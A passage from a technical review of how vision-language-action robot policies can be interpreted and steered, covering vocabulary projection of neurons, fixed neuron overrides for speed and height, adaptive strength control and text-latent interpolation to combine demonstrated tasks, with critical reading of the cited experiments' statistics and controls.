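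Ordinary words changed much less. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions appeared 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning, with a mean z-score of 1.0. That score would be noise for a single token but is harder to dismiss as an average over 200, although variants such as "low" and "LOW" tend to rise together and so aren't independent evidence.

Another comparison suggests that training for a particular kind of action mostly affects the later layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks, one that outputs action tokens and another, OpenVLA-OFT, that outputs continuous commands. On identical images, their average activations were almost the same in layers 1 to 15 (cosine similarity above 0.999), but the similarity fell to 0.92–0.94 in the last layer.

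### From the word "slow" to slowness

A neuron that promotes "slow" may not represent slowness. For their robot experiments, Häon and colleagues searched the neurons' top-10 token lists for keywords and chose six neurons per concept. Some of these neurons fit their labels poorly. In the "low" group, one neuron's list alternates between "low" and "high", and another neuron promotes "low", "medium" and "high". "Height" or "level" would describe both better. A third neuron's list mixes "low" with names from computer code, such as "PerformLayout".

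For the "slow" group, they searched for both "slow" and "safe", and three of the six neurons promote "safe". One of the others promotes "slow" together with four action tokens. This might be a direct link between the word and a kind of movement, but they don't report which movements those tokens encode.

Labelling by hand is also slow. In 2022, Geva and colleagues found that labelling one vector took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, labelling all of OpenVLA's vectors would take about 50,000 hours. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. For each OpenVLA neuron, they averaged the embeddings of its top 20 tokens, weighted by probability, and searched for the averages closest to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". They still had to remove neurons with mixed meanings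 by hand, and kept ten. This kind of search can also return neurons that promote words with different meanings. When Häon and colleagues ran a similar search for "up", one of the neurons it returned also promoted "Down" and another also promoted "left".

Even a perfectly clean list shows only what a neuron's value vector adds to the stream. It doesn't show when the neuron is active, which depends on the key. A model trained on web text learns to predict the word "slow" in many contexts that have nothing to do with moving an arm. If a neuron represents slowness in a robot policy, it should be active when the robot ought to move slowly. Checking this requires running the policy on recordings, so the method is no longer data-free.

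In language models, the two halves match only sometimes. In 2020, Geva and colleagues took the text that activated each neuron most strongly and checked whether the next word was the one the neuron's value vector ranked first. It almost never was in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

Babu and colleagues raise a separate objection about speed. They argue that OpenVLA cannot compute speed in a single pass because it sees only the current image, and that a value vector's correlation with speed doesn't show that the neuron controls it. They are right that the policy can't measure how fast the arm is moving from one image. However, the policy chooses how far the arm moves with each command, and at a fixed command rate that distance sets the intended speed. A neuron could therefore represent "take small steps" without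 any memory of earlier images.

### Early layers

Projection applies the last layer's vocabulary to every layer. Geva and colleagues admitted in 2020 that this "naïvely" assumes all layers use the same space, and suggested that the lower layers may not. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from 2026, still lists this assumption as the method's main limitation. But the 2022 annotators found recognizable concepts at every depth, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong.

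Comparisons between layers are hard to interpret. Babu and colleagues searched all of OpenVLA's layers, and most of the neurons they found were in the second half. Motion concepts may be concentrated there, or the early layers may contain them in a form that the output matrix doesn't pick up. Counts of action tokens in early layers are uncertain for the same reason.

A clear label does not guarantee influence either. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) examined vectors trained to steer language models. Vectors for late layers projected onto recognizable words related to contrast and reconsideration, while others projected mostly onto fragments and symbols. Yet steering worked worse at the late layers. If neurons in a robot policy behave similarly, choosing the ones with the clearest lists may miss the most influential ones. Determining whether a neuron affects movement at all requires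 experiments that override it.

### Policies without a vocabulary for actions

A continuous action expert outputs numbers, so no output matrix links its value vectors to words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) concludes that reading activations through the vocabulary does not carry over to VLAs, because their actions are not words. We can still project the value vectors in the vision-language part of π0 or π0.5 onto the vocabulary.

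In the largest count so far, Grant and colleagues projected all the feed-forward neurons in π0.5's PaliGemma and sorted them into five categories. They assigned 40% of the 16,384 neurons in the last layer to motion verbs, up from 26% in the first. The share assigned to the gripper rose from 6% to 18%, while the share assigned to objects fell from 22% to 18%. They interpret this as a shift from representing the scene to representing the action to take.

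However, Jin and colleagues point out that π0.5 passes keys and values from PaliGemma's attention layers to the action expert, then discards PaliGemma's final output. The last feed-forward layer comes after the last attention step, so the motion neurons in that layer cannot affect the arm's continuous commands. The shift could still be real in the layers just below.

The categories together also cover a suspiciously high 97% of the neurons in that layer, although human annotators regularly find vectors with no pattern at all. Grant and colleagues projected onto a list of words chosen for the purpose, which may have given nearly every neuron a label, even those with no clear pattern. They report no random-vector control for these counts. In the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT, they linked 7,245 of 11,008 neurons to "in" and 6,727 to "on", so at least 2,964 neurons must have both labels.

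In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) substitute an "action lens" for the missing vocabulary. It applies the policy's own action output layer to its intermediate activations, which gives a provisional command at each layer and denoising step. They kept the image fixed and changed the instruction given to four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Random sentences changed the provisional commands most, followed by the name of another visible object, then the name of an absent object.

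The lens needs images and instructions as input, and it shows how a command develops but doesn't name concepts. In principle, one could apply the same output layer to the action expert's value vectors. This would describe each neuron by how it shifts the motor commands instead of by a list of words, again without any data.

### Projection in newer models

Navigation models suit the method better because the movements they choose from have ordinary names: forward, left, right and stop. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four of these models in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* and selected neurons whose top tokens included a word for the target concept. They conclude that the models keep semantic structure from their vision-language backbones. They also used the output vocabulary to map which parts of an image supported each word. The maps located stairs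 and doors well but were noisy for "move forward". Even in these models, the vocabulary seems to work better for objects than for actions.

The most serious challenge comes from Galaxea's G0.5, a policy that should be an ideal case. It writes a short plan, then a token that selects an arm, then action tokens, all from one vocabulary and with the same weights. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) read its activations with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of vocabulary projection that corrects for the effect of later layers. They then swapped the "left" and "right" components of those activations.

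The edit changed the side named in 45 of 51 written plans. In the 35 cases where an arm had originally reached for something, the edit never made the other arm reach instead, though in 11 the arm stopped. Changing the word in the instruction switched the arm in 10 of the 35. Uncorrected directions taken straight from the output matrix gave the same results. In G0.5, the directions we can read as "left" and "right" therefore control what the model writes but hardly affect which arm moves. Lenses fitted on the action tokens failed, returning the same quotation mark at most positions.

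This result comes from one model, and Palnitkar and Kurdydyk decoded the movements without running them on a robot. G0.5 is also unusual in that 18 of its 24 layers use a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention, and the action tokens depended mainly on that memory. But the design alone doesn't explain the split between words and actions. Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with the same architecture and no robot training, followed its written plan in 716 of 800 trials on a simple text task, even when the plan contradicted the instruction. Robot training may have caused the split, but G0.5 could not do the text task, so the models' different results may also come from the difference between the tasks.

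## Steering a policy by overriding chosen neurons

Researchers can directly test whether a "slow" neuron affects the arm by holding its activation at a fixed value while the policy runs and watching what the robot does. In 2022, Geva and colleagues used value vectors to control GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. Häon and colleagues later applied the idea to robot policies, first in simulation and then on a real arm.

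### The procedure

The first step is to choose a set of neurons, $S$, whose top words match a concept. For most of their experiments, Häon and colleagues read the word lists and picked the neurons by hand. For "up", they averaged the embeddings of each neuron's top five tokens, grouped neurons with similar averages using 10, 20 or 40 nearest neighbours, and took the group closest to the embedding of "up". Babu and colleagues later used a similar search with each neuron's top 20 tokens.

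The second step is to choose a constant $\alpha$. Each time the policy runs, it computes its activations as usual, and then a few lines of added code replace those of the chosen neurons:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The resulting change passes through the remaining layers as usual. The override adds very little time. Babu and colleagues measured 0.187 seconds per step for OpenVLA without an override and about 0.197 with one.

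Häon and colleagues also tried a variant that fixes only one of the two factors in each activation. The other factor still depends on the input and can reverse the direction of the steering. In exploratory tests on OpenVLA, the variant performed about as well as the full override. This is slightly worrying because the direction is supposed to matter, but perhaps the second factor rarely changes sign for the neurons they chose.

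### The size of the push

Subtracting the unsteered layer from the steered one gives the change in the residual stream. The neurons outside $S$ cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha\, w_i - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, w_i = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

The push therefore depends on each neuron's normal activation. An inactive neuron gets the full push of $\alpha w_i$, and a neuron already at $\alpha$ gets none. If a neuron's normal activation is above $\alpha$, the override weakens the concept it was meant to strengthen. An overridden neuron also stops responding to the scene, since it contributes $\alpha w_i$ whatever the cameras show.

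For a small numerical case, take a residual stream of two numbers and two neurons that both rank "slow" first. Their value vectors are $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(1, 0.5)$, and their normal activations are 2 and −1. With $\alpha = 4$, the shift is

$$(4-2)\,(1.5, -0.5) + (4+1)\,(1, 0.5) = (3, -1) + (5, 2.5) = (8, 1.5)$$

Suppose the unsteered stream after this layer is $(2, 1.5)$ and the output matrix has rows $(2, 0)$ for "slow", $(1, -1)$ for a 1 mm step and $(0.5, 1)$ for a 5 mm step. The policy takes whichever step scores higher.

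| Strength | Shift | Score of "slow" | Score of 1 mm step | Score of 5 mm step | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | – | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 mm |
| α = 2 | (3, 1.5) | 10 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 mm |
| α = 4 | (8, 1.5) | 20 | 7 | 8 | 5 mm |
| α = 8 | (18, 1.5) | 40 | 17 | 13 | 1 mm |

The score of "slow" rises at every strength, but the arm slows down only at the highest. At $\alpha = 2$ the override favours the larger step because it changes only the second neuron, whose value vector aligns better with the 5 mm token. A real policy is even less predictable because its later layers also react to the shift.

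### Fast and slow clusters in simulation

Häon and colleagues tested overriding neurons on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, using a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for that suite. They hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 and 20 neurons and set them to strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20. They ran each task ten times per configuration, for a total of 2,400 rollouts.

On average, the fast clusters moved the robot's hand 27.73% further than the slow clusters did, and in some configurations 148.54% further. These figures compare the clusters only with each other, so we can't tell from them whether the fast clusters sped the arm up or the slow clusters slowed it down.

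The effect was also uneven. The reported effect sizes (the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual results) range from −0.091, where the slow cluster moved the arm slightly further than the fast one, to 1.419, which is very large. Häon and colleagues describe this range as "consistent directional influence", which seems to overstate the consistency.

They also report that all ten matched comparisons were significant at p < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of −0.091. In a paired test on 100 rollouts, an effect that small would normally give a p-value above 0.3, and reaching p < 0.001 would take about 1,300 pairs. Perhaps they counted individual time steps, which are not independent, or perhaps the paired rollouts were almost identical. Either way, the effect size is more informative than the p-value.

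### Early and late layers

Häon and colleagues used the "up" clusters to test where in the network an override works best. They drew neurons from the first half of OpenVLA's layers, the second half, or all of them, with three cluster sizes and six strengths for each.

| Neurons drawn from | Mean Y-displacement of the hand |
|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.007 |
| Late layers | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

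The effect size, reported without a unit, was −0.376 between early and late layers and −0.321 between early and all layers, but only −0.062 between late and all layers.

The last comparison is less informative than it looks, because nine of the ten neurons in the one full-depth cluster they list come from the second half of the network. "All layers" is therefore nearly the same intervention as "late layers", and we should expect similar results. Babu and colleagues also found mostly late neurons in their search.

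The choice of axis is also odd for a concept like "up", because Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for vertical movement in LIBERO. If the axes were the same here, this experiment measured how far an "up" cluster pushed the hand sideways. It would still show that late neurons affect movement more than early ones, but not that the "up" neurons raise the arm.

### Low, high, slow and fast on a real arm

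The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm with one camera overlooking the table and another on the wrist. The robot put a toy penguin in a basket in one task and a toy seal on a plate in the other. Häon and colleagues tried to change how high the arm carried the penguin and how fast it moved the seal. For each of the four concepts, they set the six neurons they had picked by keyword to $\alpha = 10$.

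They compared each override with three controls:

- the unsteered policy
- the unsteered policy with words added to the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket"
- an override of six randomly chosen neurons at the same strength

Each condition had ten rollouts. The "low" cluster produced the lowest trajectories of any condition, and the "slow" cluster produced the smallest movements per step. Both had a stronger effect than the added words. Overriding the "high" cluster, the "fast" cluster, or random neurons gave results similar to the unsteered policy. Häon and colleagues caption the videos on their project page as if all four clusters had worked, describing the robot as completing the task "at a faster speed" under the "fast" cluster, but the measurements in the paper are more reliable than the captions.

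The random control is weaker than it seems, partly because the random override may have been a much smaller push. Six unrelated vectors of equal length mostly point in different directions, so their sum is only about 2.4 times as long as one of them. Six vectors that all promote "low" point in more similar directions, so their sum can be up to six times as long. The control also used only one random set of six neurons for the whole evaluation.

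But the failed clusters fill this gap fairly well. The "high" neurons also share a direction, so overriding them should push about as hard as overriding the "low" ones, yet the arm moved normally. This makes it unlikely that "low" worked just because the push was large.

### Why "high" and "fast" had no effect

Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal trajectory as high and fast. That is possible, but the training episodes for the penguin task were split equally among low, medium and high, so a policy that imitated them evenly would have had room to go higher. Comparing the unsteered heights with those in the demonstrations would help settle this.

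Another possible explanation is that the neurons were poorly chosen. Two of the six "fast" neurons promote "risk" instead, because the search used both keywords. A risky movement isn't necessarily quick. However, half the "slow" neurons promote "safe", and overriding that cluster still worked.

The layers the neurons are in might also matter. If the published neuron numbers run through the layers in order, as they do for OpenVLA, all twelve "high" and "fast" neurons are in layers 15 to 17 of 18, while the "low" cluster includes a neuron from the first layer and the "slow" cluster includes neurons from layers 5 and 7. A change in an early layer passes through more layers before it reaches the action. But this explanation is only a guess, because early neurons had almost no effect in the OpenVLA simulations and nobody seems to have tested it.

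### Two meanings of "no data"

Häon and colleagues write in their abstract that the method works "without fine-tuning, reward signals, or environment interaction". In the introduction, they claim only that selecting the intervention needs no such data. That narrower claim is true, since nobody had to record a robot moving slowly to find the "slow" cluster.

Häon and colleagues did need data to make the robot work. They fine-tuned a separate model for each task for 5,000 steps, using 75 joystick recordings with the penguin and 120 with the seal. A laboratory whose policy already works on its robot could skip this stage.

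Those recordings also contained the unlabelled variations that the researchers wanted to steer, with 25 episodes at each height and 40 at each of three speeds. The policy must have learned several ways of doing the task without any words to tell them apart. This makes the result more interesting, because neurons that promote "low" shifted the policy towards low trajectories that nobody had labelled as low. But the result is also narrower, because the override may only have selected a behaviour that the policy had just learned. We can't infer that it would make a policy move in a way that none of its demonstrations showed.

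Fine-tuning the policy only on medium heights and then overriding the "low" neurons could distinguish these explanations. If the arm still went lower, the effect would have to come from something broader than the recent demonstrations.

The same recordings put the prompt control at a disadvantage. Every penguin episode had the instruction "place penguin in basket", whether the arm went high or low, so the fine-tuning data didn't link a word like "low" to a low trajectory. Huang and colleagues' experiments on lock-in show how easily a policy fine-tuned on a narrow set of instructions stops responding to changes in wording.

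Jin and colleagues got the opposite result on a robot whose π0.5 policy had been fine-tuned to approach red or yellow chips according to the instruction, which did link the words to the behaviour. They gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and overrode six neurons for one colour, again at a strength of 10. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

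So anyone who can still record new demonstrations should probably write "low" or "high" in the instructions and then ask the policy for the one they want. Overriding neurons makes more sense for a policy trained on old recordings that vary in ways nobody wrote down.

### Actions that the robot predicted but did not carry out

In the height test, the arm executed the steered commands. In the speed test, it executed only the unsteered commands, and Häon and colleagues measured the average distance between successive predicted actions for each variant.

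This is a fair test of whether an override changes the next few commands, but every prediction started from a position the arm had reached at its normal speed. An arm that had actually moved slowly would have been further behind after each chunk, and its cameras would have shown different images.

From there, the policy might keep moving slowly and finish late, or it might take larger steps to catch up, which would cancel part of the effect. It might also stop altogether. Häon and colleagues raise this risk when they warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Their speed test can't distinguish these cases, since a policy about to get stuck would also produce small steps. The test supports the claim that the "slow" neurons affect predicted actions, but not that they make a robot do its job more slowly.

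### Too much strength

Häon and colleagues report how far and how high the arm moved, but not how often it completed its tasks. Babu and colleagues measured both movement and task completion. They tried to raise or speed up the robot's hand by overriding OpenVLA neurons at three fixed strengths, with 20 rollouts for each of the 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites. The table averages their results over the suites.

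| Strength | Success when steering height | Mean height | Success when steering speed | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 71% | 79.2 cm | 71% | 14.2 cm/s |
| α = 5 | 71% | 79.1 cm | 72% | 14.4 cm/s |
| α = 10 | 71% | 79.0 cm | 58% | 14.1 cm/s |
| α = 20 | 27% | 75.6 cm | 2% | 12.3 cm/s |

At strengths of 5 and 10, the override barely changed the average height or speed. At 20, the robot failed most of its tasks, and its hand was lower and slower on average than before, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. In one rollout, the steered arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into. In others, an arm steered for speed knocked over nearby objects.

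Babu and colleagues conclude that strong fixed steering produces the wanted behaviour but lowers task success. For height, they add up how far the hand is above a threshold over the whole rollout. At $\alpha = 20$ this total rose in two suites and fell in the other two. Failed rollouts probably inflate it, because they tend to run until the time limit and so add up height for longer. The evidence for speed is stronger on a different benchmark, simulated tasks based on the BridgeData V2 dataset. There, a strength of 20 raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, while success fell from 40% to 15%.

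This may be a harsher test than the original. Babu and colleagues chose their neurons using the words for six directions, including "up" and "down". If they set all ten neurons to the same constant, some of their effects would have cancelled out.

Even so, the results cast doubt on the largest effects in the earlier simulations, which used the same model and one of the same suites. The 148.54% figure may come from an override so strong that the robot could no longer do its task. Without success rates for those runs, we can't tell whether the robot was moving quickly but under control or just flailing.

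Whether a given $\alpha$ is large also depends on the neuron. A value of 10 may be ordinary for one and far outside the normal range of another, and Häon and colleagues don't report what activations their neurons usually have. Recording activations over just a few existing episodes would give the user a sensible range to start from without new robot time, though the choice of strength would then depend on data.

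Another remedy is to adjust the strength while the robot moves. Babu and colleagues did this with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering. It measures the error $e_t$, meaning the gap between the target height or speed and the current one, and sets

$$\alpha_t = 4.0\, e_t + 0.5 \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + 1.0\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

limited to values between 0 and 20. The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Success stayed at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. But the average height and speed also stayed at about their unsteered levels, so the controller may have preserved success mainly by changing very little. It did somewhat better on the BridgeData tasks, where speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and success from 40% to 46%.

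They also trained a small network to choose the strengths by trial and error, with a reward that included finishing the task. In LIBERO, success rose to 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed. This method needs new rollouts with success labels and a separately trained controller for each task, so it loses the main advantage of overriding neurons. The reward for finishing also makes it hard to tell whether the steering caused the higher success rate.

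### Neurons whose meaning shifts

Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can change between models, between tasks and over time. A vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

Fine-tuning can change a neuron's value vector or the later layers that respond to it, so a cluster chosen in one version of a model may not work in the next. Projecting the new value vectors onto words would reveal changes in the vectors without any robot data. It would miss changes in the later layers, because the word list could stay the same while the effect on the arm changed.

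A neuron can also have different effects even when the weights stay the same. The override adds the same vector whether the arm is reaching for a cup, closing its gripper or letting go, but the rest of the stream differs each time. An override that lifts the arm while it carries the cup might pull it away from the handle during the grasp. One could apply the override only while the arm carries something, but then another part of the system has to detect when that is.

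### Overriding neurons in policies with an action expert

The failure on the red and yellow chips may have had another cause. In π0-FAST, even a late override can change the actions, but in π0.5 an override has to reach the separate action expert through later attention layers.

Jin and colleagues measured how quickly this influence fades. They trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and switched off 16 randomly chosen features at once in a single layer of the vision-language part. Doing this in the first layer reduced the average success rate across four LIBERO suites from 97% to 51%, but in the second-to-last layer the rate stayed at about 98%. Neurons with clear word lists are often in the late layers, where an override has the least influence on a policy like π0.5. Later comparisons with prompting and linear control also found mixed results for value vectors on this model.

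The method still has some effect on models with an action expert. Makowski and colleagues tested it on DualVLN, a navigation model whose vision-language part passes information to a separate network that generates the movements. They set neurons for the wanted direction to 10 and those for the opposite direction to −10. Promoting "forward" over "turn" gave 3.2% more forward movements and 19.3% fewer left turns, but only 0.8% fewer right turns. Promoting "left" over "right" gave 7.8% more left turns and 3.0% fewer right turns. All these changes are in the intended direction, but they come from only five episodes, without a random-neuron control. The word lists also don't explain why left turns responded so much more than right turns.

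## Recalling and combining tasks from existing demonstrations

Choosing neurons by their word lists needs no robot data, but the words often did not predict well what the arm would do. A laboratory that already has demonstrations can run them through the frozen policy and store its activations during a task, without guessing which neurons matter. Li (2025) did this with π0 in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, using the stored activations first to make the policy repeat a task and then to combine two tasks into a new one.

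### Text latents

Each word of an instruction enters π0 as a vector that stays the same for the whole episode. Deeper in the network, the residual streams at the word positions keep changing, because the words attend to the camera images. Li took a π0 model fine-tuned on LIBERO, ran it on 20 demonstrations of a task and recorded these streams after every layer except the last, whose output the action expert never reads. The average over all time steps is the task's text latent:

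$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |B_k|} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in B_k} h(i)$$

Here $K$ is the number of demonstrations, $B_k$ is the set of time steps in demonstration $k$, and $h(i)$ holds the activations at all word positions and layers at step $i$. The text latent has a separate vector for each word position in each layer. For a nine-word instruction with one token per word, the latent contains 17 × 9 × 2,048, or about 313,000, numbers.

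Averaging removes whatever changes from frame to frame but keeps the instruction and anything constant in the images, such as the cabinet's position. Despite its name, a text latent may therefore contain a lot of information about the scene.

To test whether the text latent $\mathcal{T}$ captures the task, Li replaced the instruction with spaces, which removed the words but left their positions to write to. Li then added $\mathcal{T}$ to the activations at every step, $h(i) \leftarrow h(i) + \mathcal{T}$. The table shows success rates over 100 rollouts per suite.

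| Input | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank instruction | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank instruction plus text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |

LIBERO-Goal is the most convincing case. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the starting images don't show which task the robot should do, and a policy that completed a random task would score 10%. The text latent must have supplied that information. Li also decoded text latents back into prompts, and these prompts can work even when people can't read them.

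### Blending two tasks

Many new tasks begin like one familiar task and end like another. Li's text latent interpolation moves gradually from the first task's latent, $\mathcal{T}^1$, to the second's, $\mathcal{T}^2$. At step $i$, the progress is $\alpha = i/\lambda$, capped at 1, where $\lambda$ is the number of steps the transition should take. Li adds one mixture of the two latents and subtracts the opposite mixture:

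$$h(i) \leftarrow h(i) + \big[(1-\alpha)\mathcal{T}^1 + \alpha\mathcal{T}^2\big] - \big[(1-\alpha)\mathcal{T}^2 + \alpha\mathcal{T}^1\big]$$

Collecting terms, $\mathcal{T}^1$ has the coefficient $(1-\alpha) - \alpha = 1 - 2\alpha$, and $\mathcal{T}^2$ has the same coefficient with a minus sign. The edit is therefore

$$h(i) \leftarrow h(i) + (1-2\alpha)\,(\mathcal{T}^1 - \mathcal{T}^2)$$

It favours the first task at the start, falls to zero halfway through the transition, and favours the second task at the end. Anything the two latents share, such as the same scene, cancels out. The policy also still receives the written instruction for the new task, which is its only guidance on the task at the halfway point.

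Li's main example is "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet". One demonstrated task was "put the cream cheese in the bowl", and another was "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", but in no demonstration did the arm carry the cream cheese to the cabinet. With these as the first and second task, the edit changes as follows:

| Progress α | Multiplier 1 − 2α | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Favours reaching for the cream cheese over reaching for the bowl |
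| 0.25 | 0.5 | The same at half strength |
| 0.5 | 0 | No edit |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | Favours the cabinet over the bowl as the destination, at half strength |
| 1 | −1 | The same at full strength, until the episode ends |

Subtraction helps because each task contains a movement that would spoil the new task. The cabinet task begins with grasping the bowl, and the cream cheese task ends with dropping the cream cheese into it.

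The method matches the two latents by word position, ignoring what the words mean, so it pairs "cream", the third word of one instruction, with "bowl", the third word of the other. Li pads short latents with zeros, so with one token per word, the last word of the new instruction, "cabinet", receives no edit. Yet the robot succeeded in all ten rollouts, while plain π0 failed in all ten. Information about a task is probably spread over many word positions.

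### Results on twenty recombined tasks

Li built a benchmark, libero-ood, from 20 such tasks, ten based mainly on LIBERO-Goal and ten on LIBERO-Spatial. In each task, the policy has learned to reach both where it must grasp and where it must let go, but no demonstration connects the two locations. Some tasks also use objects from LIBERO-Object.

Li compared latent interpolation with two simpler methods. Embedding interpolation blends the word vectors of the two old instructions before they enter the network. Prompt switching gives the policy the first instruction and replaces it with the second after $\lambda/2$ steps. Neither uses recorded activations. Li ran ten rollouts of each task with each method.

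| Method, applied to π0 | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction only | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| Embedding interpolation | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Prompt switching | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Latent interpolation | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Latent and embedding interpolation | 85% | 69% | 77% |
| Latent interpolation, blank instruction | 33% | 18% | 25% |

Prompt switching reaches 69% without access to the model's internals, so much of the rise from 9% to 83% seems to come from telling the policy which familiar task to do and when. The latents add another 14 points, a useful gain. Adding embedding interpolation to the latents doesn't help, and it lowers the score on the spatial tasks.

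The drop to 25% with a blank instruction may occur because the policy receives only the difference between two latents, whereas a text latent alone could restore a single task. The difference shrinks to zero in the middle of the episode, which may be just when the arm should be turning towards its new destination.

Li also tried editing one layer at a time. Several early layers gave success rates above 20%, and the rate began to fall after layer 6. No single-layer edit came close to the success rate from editing all the layers. Early edits probably work better partly because, as in π0.5, they can reach the action expert through more of the later layers.

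The robot failed one task every time. When told to move the bowl that was next to the plate onto the stove, it kept putting the bowl on the plate. Li suspects that the second task's latent was too weak, or that the first task's influence was too strong to remove.

The other policies Li tested scored about 95% on the standard suites, but here UniVLA reached only 21%, π0-FAST 15% and OpenVLA-OFT 1%. Prompt switching, which had worked for π0, raised π0-FAST to 35% but lowered UniVLA to 2% and OpenVLA-OFT to 0%. When Li tried latent interpolation on π0-FAST, the arm tended towards the right behaviour, but the decoder often couldn't turn the model's output tokens into valid actions.

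### How newer policies score

Newer policies do better on the same 20 tasks without any steering, though none of those below matches π0 with latent interpolation. In *AC-VLA*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 150 episodes of each task.

| Policy | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | 24.1% | 17.9% |
| π0.5 | 46.6% | 35.5% |
| π0.5 with Spatial Forcing, which adds geometric training | 57.8% | 48.3% |
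| AC-VLA, a retrained π0.5 | 73.3% | 64.2% |

AC-VLA's training splits demonstrations into subtasks and hides the wrist camera's image while the gripper is closed. Hiding that image, without splitting the demonstrations, raised π0.5 from 46.6% to 67.0% on the goal tasks. This suggests that once the gripper holds the cream cheese, the close-up view triggers the rest of the old task. The problem also occurs on a real arm. Peng and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 93.7% on four demonstrated tasks but 35% on two recombinations of them.

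In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested five of Li's goal tasks with 150 trials each. On "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet", π0 still scored 0%, while π0.5 reached 78.7%. But π0.5 scored only 22.0% when the cream cheese had to go on the stove. Averaged over the five tasks, π0.5 scored 50.9% and π0 2.9%. GR00T N1.7, a more recent model than π0, scored 2.0%.

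In 49% of its rollouts, π0 instead completed a demonstrated task with the right destination but the wrong object. π0.5 tended to pick up the right object but take it to the wrong place, for example putting the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove. Yang and colleagues interpret such failures as a "vision shortcut", in which the policy infers the task from the scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Vision Overrides Language* that VLAs fall back on well-learned behaviours for a scene when they lack training on the instruction.

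That can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction clearly has some influence. Most of the ten original tasks share neither the object nor the destination with a given new instruction, yet π0 completed one of these unrelated tasks in only 0.5% of rollouts. It seems to perform a familiar task that partly matches the instruction.

Latent interpolation can also produce training data, which helps because new demonstrations are expensive to collect. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, used it to generate rollouts in simulation, kept the successful ones and trained π0.5 on them. The policy then scored 95.6% on the goal tasks and 88.2% on the spatial tasks, with no steering at run time. However, its training data included 30 to 40 generated demonstrations of each test task, so the scores don't measure how well it would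 handle combinations it wasn't trained on. They also report that plain π0 scored 16% on the goal tasks and 2% on the spatial tasks, the reverse of Li's figures, so they probably swapped the two columns.

### Who plans the new task

The results are decent evidence that π0 learned reusable parts of tasks. It had all the movements it needed but still failed 91% of the time, and an edit built from its own activations fixed most of those failures. But Li had to supply the plan for each new task by choosing two demonstrated tasks, putting them in order and setting the speed of the transition.

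For 19 of the tasks, $\lambda$ was the policy's average number of steps on LIBERO tasks. For "put the wine bottle in the bowl", Li reduced it to 14 steps because the bottle stands close to the bowl. Text latents need only existing demonstrations, but tuning $\lambda$, like tuning the strength of a neuron override, may require new rollouts.

The transition has fixed timing, regardless of the robot's progress. If the gripper misses the cream cheese and has to try again, the edit still shifts towards the cabinet on schedule, and the arm may leave without the cream cheese.

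A person watching the robot can decide when Physical Intelligence's π0.7 moves to the next step. Ai and colleagues describe coaching the model in words through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the coaching sessions to fine-tune a second, high-level policy that gives the instructions without a person. This resembles prompt switching, but the switches depend on what has happened so far, and the final version requires training.

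### Object names tied to locations

The meaning of "cream cheese" to π0 is less clear than the success rates suggest. In one of Li's tasks, the robot had to put orange juice on the stove. The juice stood where the wine bottle had been in the demonstrations, and the bottle stood where the cream cheese had been. Li steered π0 with the latents and word embeddings of a task about the wine bottle. The arm picked up the juice, even though the bottle was within reach. Four tasks of this kind had an average success rate of 85%.

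Two further tests used LIBERO-Object, in which the target is always in either the centre or the top right corner of the scene. Li first replaced the ten instructions with two, using "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. The four policies still picked up the right object in 86% to 99% of rollouts, even though the name was usually wrong. Li then moved the targets elsewhere and restored the correct names, and all four policies scored zero. The arm went to the old location, grasped whatever was there and put it in the basket.

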